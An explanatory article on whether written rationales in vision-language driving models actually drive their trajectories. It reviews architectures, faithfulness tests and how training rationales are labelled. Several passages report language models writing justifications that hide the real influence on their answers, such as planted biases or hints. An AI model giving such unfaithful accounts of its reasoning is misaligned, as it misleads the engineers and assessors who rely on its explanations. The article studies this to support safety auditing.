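# Language rationales in vision-language driving models: do they determine the action, and can they support a safety argument?

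## What driving rationales are, and what it would take for them to explain an action

Some self-driving systems output written text along with the path the car should follow. Given camera images of a city street, such a system might write "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" and then output a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the car over the next three to six seconds. Here the positions get closer together because the car is braking. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) use that sentence as the opening example in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* and point out that it makes two claims: that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre, and that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing. Both can be false even when there is a pedestrian and the car does slow down.

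The general word for such text is *rationale*. Developers also call it a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a Chain of Causation.

Developers would like to rely on rationales because an end-to-end network, which maps sensor data straight to driving commands, is hard to inspect without them. If the car brakes for no visible reason, an engineer has no explanation to read. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues) lists this opacity among the obstacles to safety auditing. Passengers have other uses for an explanation. The survey in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) offered participants several reasons for wanting one, including to learn what the car would do next and what it would have done if something had been different. Both concern situations that have not occurred, so a rationale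 helps only if it reflects what actually determines the car's actions. A safety assessor also needs to predict the car's behavior, with more at stake. If the car slowed because of a pedestrian, as its rationale states, the assessor has some ground to expect it to slow for the next one, and might cite the rationale in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use).

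Researchers already rely on text in this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning by how much each paper's case depended on the text. Of the 37 papers on autonomous robots, 14 had a method or a safety argument that fails if the text does not reflect the model's computation. They also give a hypothetical example of how a wrong rationale could mislead engineers. A car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, the text reports no obstacles ahead, and the engineers debug the wrong fault.

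### The model, its inputs and how researchers measure its output

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a network that takes camera images and text and outputs both language and a driving action. In the layout Jiang and colleagues describe, a vision encoder turns the images into numerical features, a language model processes these together with any instruction, and an action decoder produces the driving output. That output can be steering, throttle and brake commands, but more commonly it is a trajectory that a conventional controller follows. The earliest of these systems used language only to describe the scene while a separate controller drove, so the text could not have been controlling the car. Later designs made language part of the path that leads to control.

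Most VLAs also receive the *ego history*, which is the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration. A car that has been braking for the past second will usually keep braking for the next one, so a model could output a sensible trajectory at the crosswalk by extending the car's recent motion, with little use of the camera images and none of the text.

Researchers compare trajectories with two distances. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between two trajectories over all their points, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between their end points. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the model outputs one position per second:

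- keep speed: 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres ahead; slow down: 9, 16, 21 and 24 metres ahead
- ADE = (1 + 4 + 9 + 16) / 4 = 7.5 metres; FDE = 40 − 24 = 16 metres

Developers normally compute these distances between the model's trajectory and a human driver's, so a smaller distance means a closer imitation. Experiments on rationales often compare two trajectories from the same model instead, one from before a change to its input and one from after. A large ADE then means that the change had a large effect on the trajectory, but it doesn't show which trajectory was safer.

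Tests also differ in whether the model's output affects what happens next. In *open-loop* testing, the model receives recorded scenes, and the trajectory it outputs does not change the recording. In *closed-loop* testing, a car, usually a simulated one, follows the model's output, which affects what the model sees next. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of reasoning in driving models, that errors in the reasoning can compound because each action changes the next observation. Open-loop tests cannot show this, but they are far easier to repeat with one thing altered, which most experiments on rationales require.

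### Faithful, plausible and useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a human reader and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. They give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people, whose output is plausible but isn't guaranteed to be faithful. Many driving models acquire their rationales in a similar way.

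Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, because a judge who understood the model well enough to mark its explanation would not need one. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. For the same reason, a passenger survey that finds a car's explanations helpful does not show that they are faithful.

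The paper also argues that it is unproductive to ask whether an explanation method is faithful, yes or no, since any explanation simplifies and some counterexample will always turn up. It proposes asking how faithful the method is, for which tasks and over which inputs. For example, a driving model's rationales might be fairly faithful when it stops at red lights but hardly faithful when it changes lanes.

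Barez and colleagues require a faithful rationale to name all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. If the model slowed partly because the car ahead was slowing, a rationale that mentions only the pedestrian is incomplete. Barez and colleagues also ask for sound reasoning, but concede that this is not strictly necessary, because a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately. If a VLA mistakes a mailbox for a pedestrian, brakes, and writes that it is braking for a pedestrian, it has given a faithful account of an error, which would be useful to an engineer.

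Even if a model drives better when it writes a rationale first, the rationale may not describe the decision. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a language model on multiple-choice questions and found little correlation between how much written reasoning improved accuracy and how much the answers depended on it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing the reasoning raised accuracy by about one point, yet the answers depended on the text more than in any other task but one. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, it lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the answers depended on the text more than in four tasks where it had raised accuracy.

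### Three causal structures behind the same sentence

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways a prompt, written reasoning and an answer can depend on one another. Three of them apply to driving if the scene (camera images and ego history) replaces the prompt and the trajectory replaces the answer.

In a *causal chain*, the scene determines the text and the text determines the trajectory. For example, the model detects a pedestrian and writes that it will slow down, and the action decoder brakes because of those words. The text is then a *mediator*, a step through which the scene affects the trajectory. In a *common cause* structure, the scene produces the text and the trajectory separately, so deleting the sentence about slowing down would not change the braking. *Full connection* combines the two, so the trajectory depends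 on the text and also directly on the scene.

All three structures produce the same sentence and the same braking trajectory at the crosswalk. They also have the same *agreement*, the share of cases in which the manoeuvre stated in the rationale matches the decoded trajectory. The usual benchmarks do not distinguish them either because, as Manalu and colleagues observe, these benchmarks score the text against reference answers and the trajectory against a recorded drive. Distinguishing the structures requires an intervention.

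The most direct intervention is *text replacement*. The experimenter records the model's rationale and trajectory, then replaces the rationale with another text, such as "The road is clear, so the car should keep its speed." The model then decodes the trajectory again with the same images, ego history and random seed. The complementary experiment removes the pedestrian from the images but keeps the original rationale.

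| Structure | Text replaced, scene fixed | Scene changed, old text kept | Scene changed, model writes new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Trajectory changes | Trajectory stays | Both change |
| Common cause | Trajectory stays | Trajectory changes | Both change |
| Full connection | Trajectory changes | Trajectory changes | Both change |

Removing the pedestrian and having the model generate both outputs again shows whether the text and the trajectory respond to the scene. But if both change, any of the three structures could be responsible, as the last column shows. If the trajectory changes and the rationale stays the same, a *silent failure*, then something other than the text changed the trajectory, which rules out a pure causal chain for that case.

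Bao and colleagues measured the effect of the reasoning text on the answer as the *average treatment effect*, E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z). Here Z is the prompt's instruction, X the reasoning and Y the answer, scored as right or wrong, and "do" means that the experimenter sets X instead of letting the model write it. In GPT-3.5, the causal structure differed between tasks. On maths word problems, putting random digits into the reasoning cut accuracy from 74% to 2%, while planting a wrong answer in the instruction made almost no difference, which fits a causal chain from instruction to reasoning to answer. On the addition of long numbers, corrupting the reasoning in the same way cut accuracy only from 78% to 76%, but planting a wrong answer cut it to 23%, so the model's answer did not come from the sums it wrote out.

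Training also seems to affect how much a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the addition test on newer models. Corrupted reasoning barely affected GPT-4, but it reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from almost 100% to 28%. DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Applying this to driving requires two qualifications. First, Fu and colleagues note that all language models are fully connected to some extent, because each new token can draw on everything before it. For a VLA whose action decoder has access to both images and text, the question is therefore how much of the trajectory each accounts for. Second, a rationale that is not a mediator may still be true. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled can be faithful,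 as when a driver brakes by reflex and then correctly says why. Text replacement cannot detect this kind of faithfulness, so the evidence has to come from changing the scene and checking that the stated reasons change whenever the real ones do.

### Earlier tests, in cars and in language models

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguished *introspective explanations*, which draw on the system's internal state, from *rationalisations*, which justify its behaviour after the fact. The paper's controller predicted acceleration and change of course, using an attention map that weighted some regions of the image over others. A second network received those predictions and generated a description and a reason, such as "the car slows down" and "because the light is red". Kim and colleagues built three versions of this second network. The first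 used the controller's attention map. The second had its own map, with a training penalty for differing from the controller's. The third had its own map and no penalty, and was the only version they counted as a rationalisation.

Every version produced the text after the driving command, so the text did not mediate the command. Two versions were called introspective because they attended to the regions the controller attended to. This does constrain the text, but only loosely, because a region inside the attention map may not affect the output, as the paper acknowledges.

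"Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles" trained its explanation generators on BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 dashcam videos collected for the paper. Paid annotators watched the videos, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. The paper acknowledges that these labels are themselves rationalisations by observers, and that no human can write a record of what a neural controller was "thinking". Human judges rated the generated explanations for 250 video intervals and accepted 66.0% from the version with the penalty, 64.0% from the rationalising version and 62.4% from the version that shared the controller's map. The gaps are only five intervals and four. The version tied most tightly to the controller scored lowest, which is about what one would expect if human ratings measure plausibility.

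Language-model researchers later developed sharper tests. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted a bias in the prompt, for example by reordering the options in its multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned it, while their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Newer models acknowledge such influences more often, but unevenly. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models and counted how often a model whose answer had changed acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

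Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning text itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with rows of dots. The dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain why reasoning helps. Paraphrases worked about as well as the originals, so the benefit did not come from information encoded in the exact wording. Cutting the reasoning short had the most varied effect, changing the answer in more than 60% of cases on algebra problems and in fewer than 10% on three sets of science questions.

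Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, trace much of this variation to task difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the reasoning, deleted the rest and made the model continue from there. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of corruption differed between the maths and the other sets, but difficulty was still the main factor when they matched the kind of corruption. They tested no driving models. If the pattern carries over, rationales would have least influence in routine traffic, which makes up most of what a car encounters, and their average influence over ordinary scenes would be a poor guide to their influence in the rare difficult ones.

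A positive result from text editing may also overstate how much the rationale affects the output. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave a small language model lookup puzzles and altered single reasoning steps. Editing the written step switched the answer to the predicted alternative in 88.2% of cases, while swapping the model's internal activations at that step and leaving the text unchanged did so in 76.9%. The difference may be partly a reaction to the inconsistency that the edit creates in the transcript. The size of the gap may not transfer to driving models, since the puzzles were artificial and the model was small.

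The effect of replacing a rationale is also harder to judge for a trajectory than for a multiple-choice answer, which either changes or stays the same. A trajectory nearly always moves a little, so an ADE of 0.3 metres after the replacement can't be interpreted without something to compare it with. Manalu and colleagues subtract the movement that a harmless paraphrase of the same rationale causes, then compare the remainder with how far the trajectory moves when they blank the cameras.

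## How the text is connected to the trajectory in different models

Before replacing a rationale, an experimenter has to find out where, if anywhere, the text enters the computation of the trajectory, which depends on the model's architecture. If the model computes the trajectory before it generates the text, or in a component that never receives the text, the text cannot have affected the trajectory. If the text is an input to that computation, the architecture alone doesn't establish that it affects the trajectory, because the network may have learned to give it almost no weight.

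### Two factors, and what the second may ignore

Manalu and colleagues use one notation for all the driving models they test. The model samples a rationale given the scene, which here includes any text it receives, and then a trajectory given both the rationale and the scene:

p(text, trajectory | scene) = p(text | scene) × p(trajectory | text, scene)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two outputs, even if neither affects the other. Fitting the equation is therefore no evidence that a model's text affects its trajectory. The text's effect depends on how the second factor behaves when the text changes.

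Suppose a model brakes at the crosswalk with probability 0.95 after writing that a pedestrian is entering. An experimenter then replaces that sentence with "The road is clear" without changing the images. If the model still brakes with probability 0.95, and the same holds for other texts, the second factor is just p(trajectory | scene), which is the common cause structure. If the probability falls to 0.05 and stays there whether or not the images contain a pedestrian, the factor is p(trajectory | text), which is a causal chain. If the probability falls to 0.60 and the visible pedestrian accounts for the remaining braking, the factor depends on both scene and text, which is full connection.

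Ordinary imitation training does not favour the causal chain. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduced one of the models described below, the supervised stage maximises log p(text, trajectory | scene). By the equation above, this is the sum of a term for the text and a term for the trajectory. A model scores well if its text resembles the reference text and its trajectory resembles the human driver's. No term requires the trajectory to depend on the text, and the paper acknowledges that this kind of training can produce explanations that contradict the trajectory. (NVIDIA adds a reward for consistency in a later stage.)

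The model still has access to the scene when it computes the trajectory, so a rationale it wrote from the scene adds no new information about the road. The rationale may still help by storing an intermediate result, such as "the pedestrian has priority", where later computation can easily use it. But if the network can compute a good trajectory from the images and ego history alone, it can reach a low training loss without using the rationale.

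### Text and trajectory in one sequence

In the simplest design, the language model outputs the trajectory as a continuation of its own text. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) does this with a graph of questions. Perception questions cover the key objects and their locations, prediction questions cover what these objects may do next, and planning questions cover which actions would be safe for the car. Each node is a question with its answer. An arrow from one node to another means that the model receives the first question and answer, as extra text after the word "Context", when it answers the second question. For example, the answer about a pedestrian can be context for the question of how to act around a nearby sedan.

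Two further stages produce the trajectory. In the behaviour stage, the model receives the earlier questions and answers and outputs the intended movement in words. In the motion stage, it converts those words into a trajectory, using special tokens for the coordinates. DriveLM-Agent, the paper's baseline model, is BLIP-2, a general vision-language model, and works through all five stages with the scene image as input.

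The behaviour statement is coarse. Sima and colleagues derive its label from the car's mean movement per time step, sorted into five bins for speed and five for steering, which gives 25 combinations. In the crosswalk example, the car that slows down covers 9, 7, 5 and 3 metres in successive seconds, a mean of 6. A car that covers 6 metres every second has the same mean, and so does one that brakes late and covers 10, 10, 3 and 1. All three get the same speed label, although they approach the pedestrian very differently. If the model outputs one of these trajectories rather than another, the difference must come from something other than the label, probably the image.

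Most rationales are not specific enough to determine a trajectory. "Slow down for the pedestrian" is compatible with many trajectories, and a decoder given only that sentence would probably produce poor ones. Designers therefore have a practical reason to give the decoder the scene as well, but the decoder can then choose a trajectory without using the text.

DriveLM's graph also affects which causes can appear in the rationale. Sima and colleagues train the model on all available questions but use heuristics to choose a subset at test time. An object can therefore be missing from the answers because the heuristics selected no question about it, even if its appearance in the image affected the trajectory.

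Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, drop the separate questions and have the model write one continuous output. EMMA, developed at the self-driving company Waymo on top of Google's Gemini, receives video from cameras around the car, a command such as "turn left", and the ego history written out as coordinates. Its rationale has four parts:

- a description of the weather, time of day, traffic and road
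- the critical objects, each with coordinates, such as a pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]
- what those objects are doing and may do next
- a driving decision from 12 categories, such as keeping the current low speed

The model writes the waypoints after the rationale, as ordinary decimal numbers. It generates the output one token at a time, and the probability of the whole output is the product of P(oᵢ | o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, T, V), where oᵢ is the i-th token, T the text input and V the video. A digit in the third waypoint can therefore depend on any word of the rationale, but also on the video, the ego history or the first two waypoints. The model could produce the third waypoint largely by extending the line through the first two.

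There is some reason to expect EMMA to use the last part of its rationale, the driving decision. Hwang and colleagues compute the decision label for each training example from the path the human driver actually took. When a scene leaves open whether the driver will wait or go, the label shows which one happened, so a model that uses it will predict the training waypoints better. The weather description doesn't contain this information. When the model is driving, however, it has to write the decision itself without knowing the future, and it may or may not keep relying on that line if the images suggest a different action.

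Hwang and colleagues also tried the opposite order, with the waypoints first and the rationale afterwards, and found no significant difference in quality once training had converged. They suggest that time-critical applications could use this order and stop generating as soon as the trajectory is complete. With this order, the factorisation is p(trajectory | scene) × p(text | trajectory, scene), so the rationale cannot influence the trajectory. The two may still agree closely, because the model generates the rationale after the trajectory and conditions on it.

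This result gives limited reason for caution about EMMA's rationales. It indicates that the model can drive equally well without having the rationale available first. The rationale-first version could still depend on its rationale, since two models can reach the same quality in different ways. Learning to write rationales during training could also have a benefit.

AutoVLA generates text before the trajectory but does not write the trajectory as coordinates. According to Manalu and colleagues, it combines Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, with a codebook of physical action tokens, which is a fixed vocabulary for the car's movements. The model writes a structured chain of thought that includes a rationale for the action, then decodes the action tokens from everything in its context. Replacing the text changes that context directly, so AutoVLA is convenient for text-replacement experiments,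 although the context also includes its three camera views.

Hwang and colleagues compare these two formats. Numbers written as text let a model reuse what it learned in pretraining, while special tokens make the output shorter. The choice affects speed and accuracy, but not whether the model can bypass the rationale. According to the *Alpamayo-R1* paper, AutoVLA also chooses whether to reason first or act directly, which is more relevant here. When it acts directly, there is no prior chain of thought to inspect.

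### A separate decoder after the text

ORION's trajectory planner never receives the language model's text. A first module condenses the recent views from several cameras. The language model then answers three rounds of questions, which *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes as a scene description, the detection of important objects and a driving decision. The language model compresses the result into a *planning token*, a single vector of numbers, and a generative planner produces the trajectory from that vector.

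The text can affect the trajectory only by changing the planning token. But the language model also has features from the cameras, so the token can carry information about the scene that appears in none of the answers. The developers trained the three components jointly, so any information that improves the planner's output is useful in the token, even if a person couldn't read it. The answers might also change the token through something other than their meaning, such as their length or a stock phrase. An experiment on ORION therefore has to show that the trajectory moves in the direction the new text calls for, not just that it moves when the text changes.

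Manalu and colleagues note that ORION's last answer gives the recommended action first and then the justification. Both come before the trajectory.

The Alpamayo models, from the chip company NVIDIA, give their decoder more direct access to the text. The original design puts the images, ego history, reasoning and trajectory in one sequence. A vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason, processes the images and ego history and writes a Chain of Causation, usually a single sentence such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." For each token, whether from an image or a word, the network stores intermediate results in a *key-value cache*, where later computations can look them up.

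A second, smaller network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory by *flow matching*, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. It works on 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. All the pairs start as random noise. At each step the action expert looks up the cache and calculates how to change them:

new controls = old controls + δ × v(old controls, scene, text)

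Here v is the network's output and δ is the step size, normally 0.1, so ten steps turn the noise into a plan. A simple model of vehicle motion converts the plan into positions. The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same scene and sentence can lead to different trajectories. A text-replacement experiment therefore has to fix the random seed.

The scene and the text are both inputs to v, and the formula allows the network to give the text a weight near zero. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1*, however, argues that the decisions in the reasoning should directly condition or control the trajectory.

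A decoder can rely heavily on the cached states of the words without relying on their meaning. The network computes the state for "pedestrian" after processing the images, so this state can contain visual details that are not in the sentence, such as the pedestrian's distance. The image states contain nothing from the sentence, because the network computes them before it reaches the first word. When Nguyen and colleagues replace the sentence, they rerun the network over the new words to build a new cache for them. The decoder then uses the new text states with the unchanged image states, which carry no influence from the old sentence.

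During training, the backbone also learns to output the trajectory as 128 discrete tokens that follow the reasoning. NVIDIA does not use these tokens for driving. The paper gives speed as one reason: on the hardware it tested, generating them took 222 milliseconds, against 8.75 for the action expert. With the action expert, the total was 99 milliseconds, of which 70 went to writing a 40-token rationale. The text is therefore already the slowest step, and it could not be much longer if the car is to replan about ten times a second.

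Alpamayo thus has two ways to produce a trajectory, discrete tokens and an action expert, and they may depend on the text to different degrees. The discrete tokens share a training objective with the reasoning, and NVIDIA says that this makes it easier to apply reinforcement learning to both together. The action expert is trained separately, with its training signal blocked from changing the backbone, so it can use only what the cache already contains. A close connection between the text and the discrete tokens would be encouraging, but the action expert's trajectory is the one that needs testing because the car follows it.

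### Which Alpamayo release has which parts

Researchers often compare Alpamayo-R1 with Alpamayo 1.5 to see how reinforcement learning affects the link between text and action, but they disagree about how the two releases differ. Manalu and colleagues say that the releases differ only in post-training, and that only 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues say that 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data.

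The notes published with NVIDIA's code (*Alpamayo 1*) say that the released 10-billion-parameter R1 model had no reinforcement-learning stage, although the paper of the same name describes one. NVIDIA renamed the model Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. The model card for its successor, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), lists reinforcement learning among the new features.

The documents support Nguyen and colleagues at least on the point that the backbone changed. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the model family, lists Cosmos-Reason for the first release and Cosmos-Reason2-8B for 1.5. The documents do not support the claim about data, since the same overview lists 80,000 hours of driving and 3 million reasoning traces for both releases. If 1.5 responds more strongly to its text than R1, reinforcement learning is a plausible cause but not the only one, because the backbone also changed.

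NVIDIA obtained the paper's reinforcement learning results with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the size of either release, so they do not describe the released models. The model card for 1.5 repeats the headline figure, a 37% improvement in consistency between reasoning and action, next to a leftover reminder to update the number for the 10-billion-parameter model.

The released models also receive less input than the paper's description of a two-second history might suggest. By default, version 1.5 receives four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, and 16 past positions of the car at ten per second, covering about 1.6 seconds. The position history therefore reaches about four times as far back as the video, and the decoder could use it to simply extend the car's recent motion.

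Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) presents this as a way to steer the trajectory with phrases such as "turn left in 200m". A model that follows such commands can act on words, but this is limited evidence that its rationale affects the trajectory. The model needs the command to know which way the passenger wants to go, whereas a sentence about a pedestrian in plain view mostly repeats what the images already contain.

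Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model whose weights NVIDIA released in August 2026, has the same design. NVIDIA now describes the family as cloud-based teacher models from which developers can train smaller models for the car. Evidence about how a teacher model uses its text would not automatically apply to the smaller model, which may have learned from the teacher's trajectories or internal features alone.

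### Planners beside the text, and planners that take advice

A model can also have a planning head that receives the network's internal features but not the words it generates. The text and the trajectory then have a common cause structure by design: both come from the same scene, but by separate routes, so replacing the text cannot change the trajectory. Tang and colleagues consider rationalisation after the fact the core risk of descriptive text, and they say it arises in models where a separate planner or action head produces the action.

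A model's question-answering training data do not reveal whether it has a planning head without access to its text. OmniDrive, for instance, is known for its counterfactual questions, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a test of reasoning on static frames. Training on such questions can teach a model to say what would happen if the car turned left, but whether the planner has access to the answer is a separate design decision. NVIDIA's model card lists both OmniDrive and DriveLM among the public training data for Alpamayo 1.5. That model has no such separate planning head, and it passes its text to the decoder differently from DriveLM.

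In another group of designs, the language model guides a planner that could drive without it. DriveVLM writes a plan in stages, from perception through prediction to planning, and also has a *dual-system* version that combines the language model with a conventional driving system. Nguyen and colleagues put Senna in the same group. Tang and colleagues report that DriveVLM's average distance from the recorded human path was 0.40 metres on its own and 0.31 metres in the dual system. The improvement comes from the combination, so it doesn't measure how much the written plan contributed.

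When the language model advises a separate planner, its rationale mainly explains the advice. If the model recommends slowing for a pedestrian but the planner, which has its own sensor data, brakes because of a parked van, the text matches the manoeuvre but gives the wrong reason for it. If the language model runs more slowly than the planner, its advice may also refer to a scene that has since changed. However, the separation helps investigators, who can record each piece of advice, check whether the planner followed it, and run the planner again with different advice or none.

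Giving the planner only text does not force the trajectory to depend on the reasoning it writes. Some early systems came close to this design by converting the sensor data into text and passing it to a language model that did the planning. Tang and colleagues describe a version by Azarafza and colleagues (2024) in which the language model receives a list of detected objects and the state of the vehicle, works through arithmetic and common-sense steps, and outputs brake and speed commands in a simulator. The model cannot consult the images, but the list of objects stays in its prompt while it reasons, so it can still choose the brake command directly from the list without using the steps in between.

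The designer could close that route as well only by removing the object list and the ego history before the model decodes the trajectory. The rationale would then have to contain every distance, speed and lane boundary that the path depends on. None of the models described here removes these inputs, so each can compute the trajectory without using the rationale, and in two of the arrangements below the model always does so.

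| Model | Text it writes | Route from text to trajectory | Can the trajectory bypass the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM-Agent | Linked answers on perception, prediction and planning, then a behaviour statement | Answers become context for later stages; the last stage outputs trajectory tokens | Yes, through the image |
| EMMA, rationale first | Scene, critical objects, their behaviour, decision | Waypoints follow as text in the same output | Yes, through the video, command and ego history |
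| EMMA, trajectory first | The same four parts, after the waypoints | None | Always does |
| AutoVLA | Structured chain of thought, skipped when the model acts directly | Action tokens follow in the same sequence | Yes, through the camera views |
| ORION | Three rounds of questions and answers | Compressed into a planning token, from which a planner generates the path | Yes, through visual features in the token |
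| Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 | One-sentence Chain of Causation | Action expert looks up the stored states of text, images and ego history | Yes, through the image and ego-history states |
| DriveVLM, dual system | Staged plan in language | Advice to a separate driving system | Yes, through that system's own inputs |
| Any model with a planning head that does not receive the text | Descriptions or answers | None | Always does |

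## How the rationales used in training are written

In most datasets, the reference rationales that a VLA learns to imitate come from annotators, rules or a larger model rather than from the driver. They are written after the drive, often with knowledge of what the car did next, so a model trained on them learns to justify a known outcome.

*NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven earlier driving datasets that contain language, none of which took its text from the person driving. For its own dataset, 35 experienced drivers each drove for about 40 minutes in Brisbane and explained 2,050 events between them, some in the car and some afterwards while watching a 15-second replay. The replay ran about five seconds past the manoeuvre, so hindsight could affect even drivers' explanations of their own actions. The explanations given during the replay were longer (a median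 of 19 words, against 13 in the car), which could reflect better recall or more reconstruction.

### People, rules and larger models

DriveLM has two parts with very different labels. For the real-road part, Sima and colleagues had annotators watch each whole clip and pick key frames, including frames with hints of a coming change. The annotators then chose the important objects and answered questions from templates written by five domain experts.

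For the simulated part, a rule-based program called PDM-Lite drives the car, and a script fills in sentence templates using the simulator's data and the rules the program triggered. If the program brakes because a pedestrian lowered its target speed, the log contains the actual cause, whereas human drivers leave no such log. But PDM-Lite reads positions directly from the simulator, so a label could cite a pedestrian the cameras cannot see.

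Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, take this approach further. They record which constraints were active in a rule-based planner, which candidate manoeuvres it considered and how it chose between them, then convert the record into text. They argue that labels written after the fact create a "supervision mismatch", because the text does not come from the mechanism that determined the motion. Their own labels come from the planner that determined the motion, but the VLA trained on them is a separate system, which could learn to reproduce the planner's trajectories without using the planner's reasons.

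EMMA's labels are generated automatically. Hwang and colleagues use perception and prediction models to find the critical objects, Gemini to describe the scene and the objects' behaviour, and the recorded path to derive the driving decision. This procedure does not test whether a pedestrian in the description, for example, influenced the decision. A reader will probably infer that the pedestrian did, because the rationale puts the description and the decision next to each other.

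Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples, to test whether driving models use their rationales. They gave GPT-4.1 the camera images, a structured description of the scene and the expert's future trajectory, and explicitly asked it to explain the causal logic behind that trajectory. In the prompt, they acknowledged that the future was known but instructed the model that "your tone should remain predictive" and banned phrases such as "according to the future", so the resulting labels read like forecasts. Human experts reviewed a random 10% of the samples and found the logic largely correct, but a justification written from a known outcome can also be logical.

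Other labelling prompts handle the car's future motion in different ways. *SteerVLA* (2026) gives a Gemini model a camera image and the car's future action, and asks for a one-sentence justification. *UniUGP* (2025) supplies the future waypoints but tells the model not to base its reasoning on them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) shows the model the driven path but requires the reasons about the scene to come from the still image alone. The instructions in the last two prompts can keep the future out of the text, but seeing the outcome may still affect which objects the model mentions.

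### The Chain of Causation dataset

NVIDIA designed its own labels in response to three faults that *Alpamayo-R1* identifies in earlier data:

- vague behaviour: the text says to be cautious and watch out, without naming a driving action
- superficial reasoning: the text cites sunny weather or a wide road, which did not lead to the action
- causal confusion: the text cites something that happened after the decision, because the labeller saw the whole video

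In NVIDIA's procedure, each label belongs to a keyframe, usually half a second before the car starts to react. The annotator first looks at the two seconds before the keyframe and lists the components that might matter, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. The annotator uses the next six seconds only after making this list, to discard unsafe or illegal driving and to identify the first decision after the keyframe. The annotator picks at most one speed decision from a fixed list of seven, which includes yielding and following a lead vehicle, and at most one steering decision from a fixed list of eight. Finally, the annotator explains the decision in writing, using only the listed components and any route or traffic-rule information that applies.

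This deals with vagueness and stops the text from citing events the model could not yet have seen, but it doesn't remove hindsight altogether. An annotator who has listed five components and then sees the car stop will pick the ones that explain stopping. Even in the first step, the position of the keyframe suggests the car is about to do something.

Some of the causes named in the labels are also a matter of convention. Under NVIDIA's checklist, annotators should prefer the immediate cause, so if a car stops behind another at a red light, the label should name the stopped car. The driver may have seen the light first and braked for it. The rule makes labels consistent, which helps training, but the label doesn't show which of the two the driver responded to.

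People verify only about 10% of the data, and GPT-5 writes the rest. Instead of the annotators' two-step tool, GPT-5 gets a prompt to take causes from the first two seconds and use the later video and trajectory to determine the decision. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade the labels with true-or-false questions on a set of 2,000 samples, and its grades matched human grades 92% of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form text on causal relationships. This is good evidence that the structured labels give more coherent reasons, but neither the human graders nor GPT-5 could check those reasons against the driver's own.

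| Dataset | Who or what writes the reason | Use of the future | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, real roads | Annotators | They watch the whole clip | A tenth of each batch; a failed batch is redone |
| DriveLM, simulator | Templates filled from the driving program's rules | None needed for the cause | Labelling is fully automatic |
| EMMA | Gemini and other models; an algorithm adds the decision | The decision comes from the recorded path | No human labels |
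| DriveMind | GPT-4.1 | It receives the expert's trajectory | About 10% of samples |
| Chain of Causation, human | Annotators | For the decision, not for listing causes | A second annotator, then an audit of 10–20% |
| Chain of Causation, automatic | GPT-5 | The same split, set by the prompt | Comparison with human grading |

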